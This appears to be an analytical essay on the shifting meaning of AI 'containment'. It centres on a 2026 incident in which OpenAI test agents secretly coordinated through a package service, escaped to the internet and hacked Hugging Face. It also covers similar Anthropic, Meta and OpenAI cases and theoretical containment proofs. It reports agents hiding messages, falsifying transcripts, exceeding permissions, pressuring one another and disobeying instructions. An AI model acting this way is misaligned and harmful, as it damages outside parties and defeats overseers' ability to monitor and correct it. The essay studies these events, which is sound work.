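OpenAI runs many of its training tasks and tests in sandboxes. In the spring of 2026, many of these had no internet access, and in most of them each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service called Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared this service, which could reach the internet.

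OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May. During a training run, an agent missing a file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did this "without exploiting a vulnerability", using shared credentials the company had given them to install software.

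On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the package service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access at about the same time. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a test whose agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet know about the board.

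By the end of the next day, agents had regained internet access and built a new board. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret, known as a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

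About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported the intrusion before the company knew whose agents were behind it. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

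In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR disagreed, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

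METR's explanation fits the evidence better, and OpenAI now agrees that most of the agents already had the right flag. But METR's three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

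### Six definitions and several dates

| What containment means | First failure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A program passes no information to anyone not authorised to receive it (Lampson) | An agent leaves a note for other agents | 12 May |
| An AI does not influence the people who run it (Chalmers, Yudkowsky) | None reported | – |
| Researchers can test an AI safely and trust the results (Babcock and colleagues) | Agents in other runs find the notes | 13 May |
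| A control strategy stops a program when there is reason to predict harm (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Staff learn what the agents are doing and let the test continue | 27 June, or 9 July if only actual harm counts |
| Software allows only the effects that a policy permits (Moon and Varshney) | The note or the internet access, depending on the policy | 12 or 26 May |
| Society can limit a technology or shut it down (Suleyman and Bhaskar) | None in this incident | – |

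The note of 12 May is enough to break confinement, because nobody had authorised the agent to send anything to the agents that read it. The agents were permitted to install software, and neither their valid credentials nor the service's acceptance of their files extended that permission to sending messages. A definition based on authorisation has to specify whether it means what the software allows or what the people in charge intended. In this case, the two differed for weeks.

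OpenAI writes that agents found ways to collaborate "via side channels". The agents' messages were deliberate, so "side channel" is the wrong term. In May the agents wrote messages in ordinary files, which Kemmerer would have called an overt channel, though an unauthorised one. In July they put their messages in folder names, which is closer to a covert channel.

Babcock and colleagues list isolation between tests as one of six requirements for containment, so by their definition containment failed once agents in separate runs could read each other's notes. The agents involved on 13 May were in training rather than being tested, so a strict reader might date the failure to 26 June, when agents in an ExploitGym test were sharing techniques on the board. From then on, a good score was no longer evidence of what one agent could do by itself.

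Babcock and colleagues also require the records to stay accurate, and it is harder to tell whether that happened. METR says that agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and that this happened, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps logs other than the transcripts, but anyone who had only the transcripts would sometimes have read a false account.

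A definition based on harm gives the widest choice of dates for the failure. Someone who counts predictable harm might choose 27 June, because by then the staff on call knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, which seems reason enough to predict harm. Someone who counts only actual harm might choose 9 July, when an agent took over an outside customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, or 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began. Someone who counts only injury to a person would conclude that containment never failed.

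A strategy that passes when it only has to act on what its operators know could also fail if it had to act on everything they could have known. In this incident, the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, but no monitor was running on those tests. OpenAI has since run its current monitoring software on records of the incident, and says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

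Under Moon and Varshney's definition, the date of the failure depends on the policy. If the policy allowed agents only to install packages, the first note broke it. If it banned only internet access, the failure came two weeks later. On 8 May an agent had already tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Moon and Varshney would consider that a success for the boundary, while Metere, who counts refused requests, could date the failure from that attempt.

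OpenAI had no proof for this boundary, so the incident does not contradict the theorem, but it does show how the theorem's main assumption can fail in practice. The sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but agents could get the package service to fetch things for them, and OpenAI had not accounted for that route. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who goes further and says that permission to connect to the package service meant the environment was never truly sealed off. If containment means a perfect seal, the incident was not a containment failure, because the environment was never contained.

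Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent persuading a staff member to do anything. One agent proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea as social engineering. The agents were much better at influencing one another. In one case, an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone in charge had approved.

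The philosophers' gatekeeper was a person, so this exchange falls outside their definition. But AI models are taking over as gatekeepers. OpenAI's programming product has a mode in which one model reviews another's riskier actions before the computer carries them out. A definition that covers only influence on people would miss an agent that persuaded the reviewing model to approve its actions.

The incident was not a failure in Suleyman's sense, because the model did not become available to anyone else, and OpenAI restricted access to its weights afterwards. Such a failure may come later, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Hugging Face, however, benefited from a model that had already spread. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked real attack commands, so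 they used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

### Escapes through an open door

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest case was in April. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

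The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.
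- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic stresses that the route was open and that Claude never deliberately tried to escape. It considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software around a model). Its statement uses "broken out" for OpenAI's models and "reached the internet" for its own. The next day, however, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Anthropic had said its models "broke out".

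The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has given different accounts of the events. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) said that agents from both companies escaped and evaded "containment protocols". Three weeks later, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributed the Anthropic incidents to misconfigured test environments.

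A similar argument followed when Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the internet access. Irregular agreed that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed but said, according to Cyber Daily, that the incident involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar" to the earlier cases at other companies. That description fits Anthropic's case, but OpenAI's agents had to find a flaw before they could get out.

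Whether Claude and Muse Spark escaped depends on which boundary is meant. Everyone involved intended the tests to have no internet access, and Claude was told it had none, so the models crossed the intended boundary without authorisation. They did not cross the boundary the engineers had built, because it did not block internet access. If "escape" means defeating a barrier, Irregular's denial is therefore correct. Confinement, however, is judged only by the result, and it failed because information reached people who should not have had it.

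One OpenAI case was a much purer example of an escape and caused hardly any harm. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, that it had paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks. In one failure described by IT Brief New Zealand, users had told the model to report some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

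In the GitHub case, the model got past a working barrier and disobeyed an instruction, but it only published some research outside. In the Anthropic incidents there was no barrier, and strangers' computers ran malicious code. The GitHub case would rank first among these containment failures by how well the model defeated the defences, but last by harm.

The escape of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic disclosed in April, is hard to classify for a different reason. The model was asked to escape as part of the test, so at least part of the escape was authorised.

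### "Broke containment" and "not gone rogue"

Booth's article for *Time* says that OpenAI's models "broke containment". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, as saying of the agent, "It's not gone rogue." These descriptions are compatible, because breaking containment is about where the agents got to and going rogue is about why they went there. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) uses both ideas, saying that OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment but was trying to complete its test "rather than going completely rogue".

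Woodward and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word for the agent. Woodward says that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Hobbhahn accepts that the agent had no malicious goals of its own, but he thinks "rogue" fits because its behaviour went so far beyond what OpenAI intended. In his view, hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

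The records published a month later support Hobbhahn on this point. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so the task did not force agents to join. Claude's situation differed in most of its runs, because it had been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation.

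Another dispute is about what to fix. Joshua Saxe, a security expert interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the tests. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) likewise blames weakly isolated infrastructure and too much access, and dismisses talk of an AI "takeover". Security specialists told Axios that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, and that they were more surprised that the laboratories could not see it happening in real time (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026).

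Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that even if a laboratory strengthens its sandboxes, its agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. She wants common standards for training so that models no longer have a reason to cheat. The article's headline calls this a containment problem, although the remedy she proposes is mostly alignment.

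Some evidence supports her view. OpenAI built a new test of how readily its model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and even the lower rate can still produce an attack when tens of thousands of agents are running. The result suggests that the agents' behavior mattered at least as much as the sandbox's strength. But Saxe's air gap would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do.

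### Containment after a breach

Security teams also use "containment" to mean stopping an intrusion from spreading once they have found it, before they remove it and restore the damaged systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the word this way in its guidance on responding to incidents. In this sense, containment fails if the damage keeps spreading after the response has begun.

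OpenAI's response of 5 and 6 July failed by this standard. The company took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The second response, on 20 July, went much further. Staff stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

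OpenAI's documents use both senses without distinguishing them. The statement of 21 July says that Hugging Face "detected and contained an AI agent", which is the incident-response sense. Later it says that OpenAI is strengthening "containment, monitoring, access controls", where containment means keeping the models in from the start. So Hugging Face contained agents that had already escaped containment at OpenAI. The technical report's plan has separate headings for "Security and containment" and "Incident response", but the report's "initial containment measures" of 20 July belong under "Incident response". Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't use the word "containment".

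The two senses overlap when engineers build barriers inside a system to limit the damage from a later breach. OpenAI wants a failure in one layer of its new sandboxes to "remain contained" there, which is close to what Anthropic means by limiting an agent's blast radius. A company's claim that it contained an incident is easy to misread, because it may mean either that the agents never got out or that they got out, broke into another company and were stopped a week later.

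OpenAI has also changed its response rules so that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June and somebody had rated the alert serious enough, the test would probably have stopped that day.

### What officials ask about

After Meta's disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter asking about the company's "sandboxing and containment architecture". The letter lists "real-time anomaly detection" separately, so containment there seems to mean the barriers themselves. On that reading, the attack could count as a containment failure even if Meta had detected it at once.

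State law, by contrast, defines failure by harm and sets a very high threshold. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Booth explains, a large AI company has to report an incident only when it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack, even though the agents had crossed nearly every boundary the company had set. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, says that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

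## Which disputes come from the word, and what loose use has cost

A legal threshold such as $1 billion of damage applies to an incident whatever anyone calls it. Arguments about whether containment is possible, what it includes and how long it lasts depend much more on how the word is defined. One way to test such an argument is to replace the word with each side's definition and see whether the two sides still disagree.

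Sorting premises by type also helps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) labels each premise in arguments about AI risk as factual, definitional, causal or a forecast. One example is Yampolskiy's argument, from an interview, that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The paper labels the impossibility of perpetual motion as factual, but the comparison with a "perpetual safety machine" as definitional. Someone who accepts the physics can still reject the comparison, and Yampolskiy's case then depends on his other premises, such as the claim that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

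### Whether containment is possible

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues proved that the containment problem is incomputable, and in 2026 Moon and Varshney proved that a containment layer can hold any AI to a policy. Put without the word "containment," the first result is that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it is harmful. The second is that a particular piece of software can block every action that would break a stated policy, whatever the AI requests.

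Both can be true of the same machine. For example, a containment layer that blocks every deletion works without predicting whether a program will ever attempt one.

The two definitions differ most in how they treat harmless behaviour, which a control strategy must always allow and a containment layer may refuse. To guarantee that it refused only harmful messages, Moon and Varshney's software would have to work out what each message might lead people to do, and they exclude questions of that kind.

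The two papers seem to conflict only if the reader assumes that "cannot be contained" and "containment verification" use "contain" in the same sense. Moon and Varshney do not cite the 2021 theorem, or anything by Bostrom, Lampson or Yampolskiy.

It remains a factual question how many serious harms take the form of an action that software can refuse. Moon and Varshney think that the theft of model weights, irreversible payments and tampering with an AI's monitoring all do, and that manipulation does not. Gumbau Mezquita is much gloomier about a similar barrier, a monitor written in a restricted formal language, because the AI can no longer make any decision that the language cannot express. Moon and Varshney think the same narrowness makes a guarantee strong. Gumbau Mezquita agrees with them about the tradeoff and differs mainly in minding the loss more.

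### Whether it includes an AI's goals

Bostrom's scheme puts boxing under capability control, which it separates from motivation selection. Haider's 2024 paper, *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, calls both categories containment strategies and credits the division to Bostrom. Its examples range from a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, to a programmed goal of maximising human happiness.

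Two engineers could agree on what the cage and the goal would each do and still disagree about whether the goal counts as containment, so this dispute is only about the word. But the choice of definition affects which arguments are relevant. Haider argues that people have no agreed moral code to give an AI, using the example of a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or endanger its passengers. This is evidence against containment under Haider's definition, but it is irrelevant if containment means a box, because a box does not depend on the AI's moral code.

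Some other people's statements also make no sense under the wider definition. For example, Suleyman claims that containment has to come before alignment, but under that definition alignment is part of containment.

### Whether it is temporary

"Temporary" can mean that a barrier will eventually fail or that people will eventually stop needing it. *On Controllability of AI* takes the first view, reporting general agreement that capability control is "at best" a temporary measure. Babcock and colleagues take the second, since they want containment only until an AGI shares human values. Both claims can be true, but the authors still disagree about matters of fact once the two meanings are separated.

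Suppose a contained AI rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell from today's version whether tomorrow's will be safe, so somebody has to check the new version. If the AI starts work before the check finishes, it runs uncertified, and if it waits, its users have to wait too. Testing a finite number of inputs doesn't solve the problem either. A checker that tries inputs 1 to 100 will pass a version that misbehaves only on input 101, and if the checker adds that input, the next version can misbehave only on input 102. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this shows only what is possible, and that whether a real system would behave this way is an empirical question.

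Moon and Varshney's guarantee is about the software around the AI, so it still holds if the AI rewrites itself, as long as the AI can act only through that software. Yampolskiy thinks no such guarantee can last. One of his premises in *Why They Disagree* is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself. But storing code elsewhere is an external effect, which a containment layer could block if it covered every route out.

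So they disagree about whether engineers can close every route against a superintelligence, and no definition will settle that. OpenAI's package service shows that engineers overlook routes that today's agents can find, but it is weaker evidence about a system with three narrow actions and no ability to run code.

The second kind of "temporary" can also be disputed on factual grounds. Even an AI that shared human values could fall for a plausible request, as Claude did in Anthropic's password exercise, so people might want barriers around it too.

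Even a plan that needs containment only temporarily depends on how long the barriers hold. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes to align superintelligences while keeping many of them in isolation. It leaves the design of the boxes to others and acknowledges that more boxes raise the risk of at least one escape. If 100 boxes each had an independent 1% chance of failing during the project, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%.

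### From the theorem to "the impossibility of AI containment"

One way to check whether loose use has misled anyone is to compare the 2021 theorem with what later writers took from it. *On Controllability of AI* discusses an early version of the theorem under the heading "Uncontainability". The passage opens with boxing and Chalmers's remark about leakproof systems, then turns to the theorem. A reader could easily conclude that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved something about boxes, when their result is about predicting harm.

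However, Yampolskiy kept the theorem's main limit, which is that it holds only for arbitrary programs. He also kept it in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The 2020 paper also uses "arbitrary" loosely in a passage on Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could in theory avoid undecidability by designing a particular AI to be safe instead of testing an arbitrary one. He then estimates the chance that safety researchers will build the first AGI. A top machine-learning conference can attract more than 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 100, or 1%, attend its safety workshop. If safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, their chance would be about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

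In Rice's theorem, "arbitrary" means any program at all, but in Yampolskiy's estimate it means an AI that nobody designed to be safe. Such an AI is still a single program, so the theorem does not rule out a proof about it. It would probably be much harder to check than a carefully designed one, but for practical reasons. So even if the 91% estimate is right, it does not make undecidability an obstacle again.

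Haider's account of the theorem leaves out the limit to arbitrary programs, though Yampolskiy's journal version includes it. Haider cites the 2021 paper directly and uses the journal version for other arguments, so the omission did not come simply from taking the theorem secondhand from Yampolskiy.

Haider argues, plausibly, that complete control of an AI is unattainable, defining it as fully predicting the AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. But Haider also claims in the abstract that the arguments "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Most senses of containment require much less than complete control, just as a guard can keep a prisoner in a cell without predicting what the prisoner will do there.

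Haider connects the two by writing that an effective containment strategy would have to simulate the AI's behaviour in all possible scenarios. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Alfonseca and colleagues make the narrower claim that a solution to the "harming problem", their name for predicting harm, must simulate the program. Containment measures such as an air gap, or software that refuses to send messages to outside addresses, do not simulate anything.

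A second argument fails more clearly because of loose use of the word "containment". Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys, so no AI can follow every possible order. He presents this as a limit on explicit control, which means control by direct commands. Haider repeats the paradox and concludes that it makes "absolute containment theoretically impossible". That conclusion follows only if containment means obedience. An AI in a sealed room is still contained after someone orders it to disobey.

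Haider's use of Löb's theorem has a similar gap. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, which may prevent an AI from certifying itself or a more powerful successor. This does not show that "no containment mechanism can be foolproof", because the AI inside a container does not have to verify the container.

Haider's practical advice is much more moderate than the thesis. The paper recommends monitoring AIs as they run, involving people in decisions and, like Alfonseca and colleagues, accepting a small error rate. It also calls for "realistic non-perfect containment mechanisms", so it ends by recommending containment in an ordinary sense after arguing that a much stricter kind is impossible.

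### The press release

The theorem reached the public in stronger terms than the paper had used. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development issued the press release *Computer Scientists* on 11 January 2021, and the Max Planck Society published it as *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. According to the release, the team had shown that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Near the end, the release gives the result far more accurately, saying that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

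The release also weakens its headline by mentioning that people could cut a superintelligence off from the internet and every other device. Its main objection is that this would make the machine much less useful, which is a good reason not to do it but does not make control impossible.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the theorem's authors, says in the release that nobody would know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. This fairly describes how an algorithm can fail on an undecidable problem, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody can control the machine.

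Other outlets mostly repeated the stronger claim. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, published by another author's institute, says the team had shown that control "would not be possible". ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021), published eight days after the release, stayed close to its text. IO+'s *‘Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable’* makes a similar claim in its headline, but the article describes research on whether algorithms could monitor such machines, which is closer to the theorem.

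The coverage clearly overstated the result, as the release already had. It is less clear that the word "containment" was to blame, because the headlines refer to control. The word "impossible" may have misled readers as much. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of that word: a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and "I can't see any way to do that." The theorem shows impossibility in the first sense, for one precisely defined task, but few people reading a headline would think to ask which task.

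### Eight recent uses of the word

Recent work on AI safety still uses "containment" in several senses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes containment research as keeping high-security systems safe from "internal and external threats", which would cover a thief breaking in as well as an AI breaking out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats boxing as something that "reinforces" containment, so containment there must be broader than boxing. Gumbau Mezquita's list of "containment architectures" includes having one AGI supervise another.

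The table compares these with five other works from 2024 to 2026. The comparison uses each work's own definition, or its examples if it gives none.

| Work | What containment means |
|---|---|
| Haider | Any safeguard against harmful behaviour, including shaping an AI's goals |
| *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* | Never leaking classified information |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Restricting a dangerous AI, partly by regulating its channels to the outside |
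| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Securing risky systems against threats from inside and outside |
| *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* | Physical isolation with controlled inputs and outputs |
| Moon and Varshney | Allowing only the effects that a policy permits |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Almost any restriction on an AI, or supervision of it, meant to keep it safe |
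| Pérez-Acle | Predicting harm (used only in describing the theorem) |

In three of the eight, "containment" means restricting or securing a system, and in two it means almost any safeguard. In the other three, it means preventing leaks in one, enforcing a policy at a software boundary in another, and predicting harm in the last. The eight are not a random sample, so these counts show that the meaning varies but not how common each meaning is.

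At least three of the eight cite the 2021 theorem, so they are better evidence of whether the word misleads people. Haider described the result as broader than it is. Matthew Fox, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stated his own definition and concluded that the question was still open under it. Pérez-Acle credits Alfonseca and colleagues with a way to turn a question about halting into one about harm, and warns readers against overinterpreting his own related results. He does not claim that agents in use will fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. Two of the three represented the theorem's scope correctly, but three papers are far too few to estimate how often people get it wrong.

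### The case that loose use is harmless

Fox and Pérez-Acle show that careful readers can work out the right sense of the word from a paper's definitions and proofs. Yampolskiy also did so for the theorem's scope. On this view, Haider made ordinary reasoning mistakes that a stricter vocabulary might not have prevented.

People also make this kind of mistake when they aren't using the word "containment". Melo and colleagues propose building an AI from parts that are proved safe and certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita reads this as a plan to certify safety across all finite machines, and proves that no algorithm can do that. But Melo and colleagues need to verify only the machine they build, as long as it does not rewrite itself. Both papers are about alignment, so a better definition of containment would not have prevented the mistake.

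A loose word can be useful. The *Singapore Consensus* puts internal and external threats under one heading, so researchers who worry about AIs escaping may notice tools developed against thieves, such as limits on outgoing traffic. The shared heading helps less when the threats need different defences. For example, guarding a server room does little to stop a persuasive message from an AI.

Security researchers also worked for decades with rival definitions of "covert channel", such as Lampson's and Kemmerer's. They still developed better ways to search for leaks and eventually proved that a real kernel had no storage channels.

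This is good evidence that a field can progress without agreeing on its terms. But researchers who disagreed about what to call a channel could still measure how many bits per second it carried. Moon and Varshney's definition provides a comparable test, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof. A definition as broad as Haider's has no such test, so two people who use it may not discover that they mean different things.

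Loose use could do the most harm if people gave up on useful barriers because they had read that containment is impossible. Haider does want to move resources from the pursuit of complete containment to risk management, and a funder who had seen only the headlines might go further. Showing that this has happened would take evidence from funding decisions or from researchers who changed their plans, and neither Haider's paper nor the press coverage provides any. Research did not stop. Four years after the theorem, the *Singapore Consensus* still listed containment as a growing challenge, and Moon and Varshney published their proof a year after that.

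Loose use of the word could also falsely reassure customers. Someone might buy a "contained" agent expecting that no data can leave it, when the developer has promised only to limit the damage. Claude's upload of a user's files to an attacker's account shows how that expectation could prove wrong, but not that the user had misunderstood the word.

The damaging misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was about whether the test machines could reach the internet. They could have settled that by checking the connection, but not by agreeing on a definition of containment.
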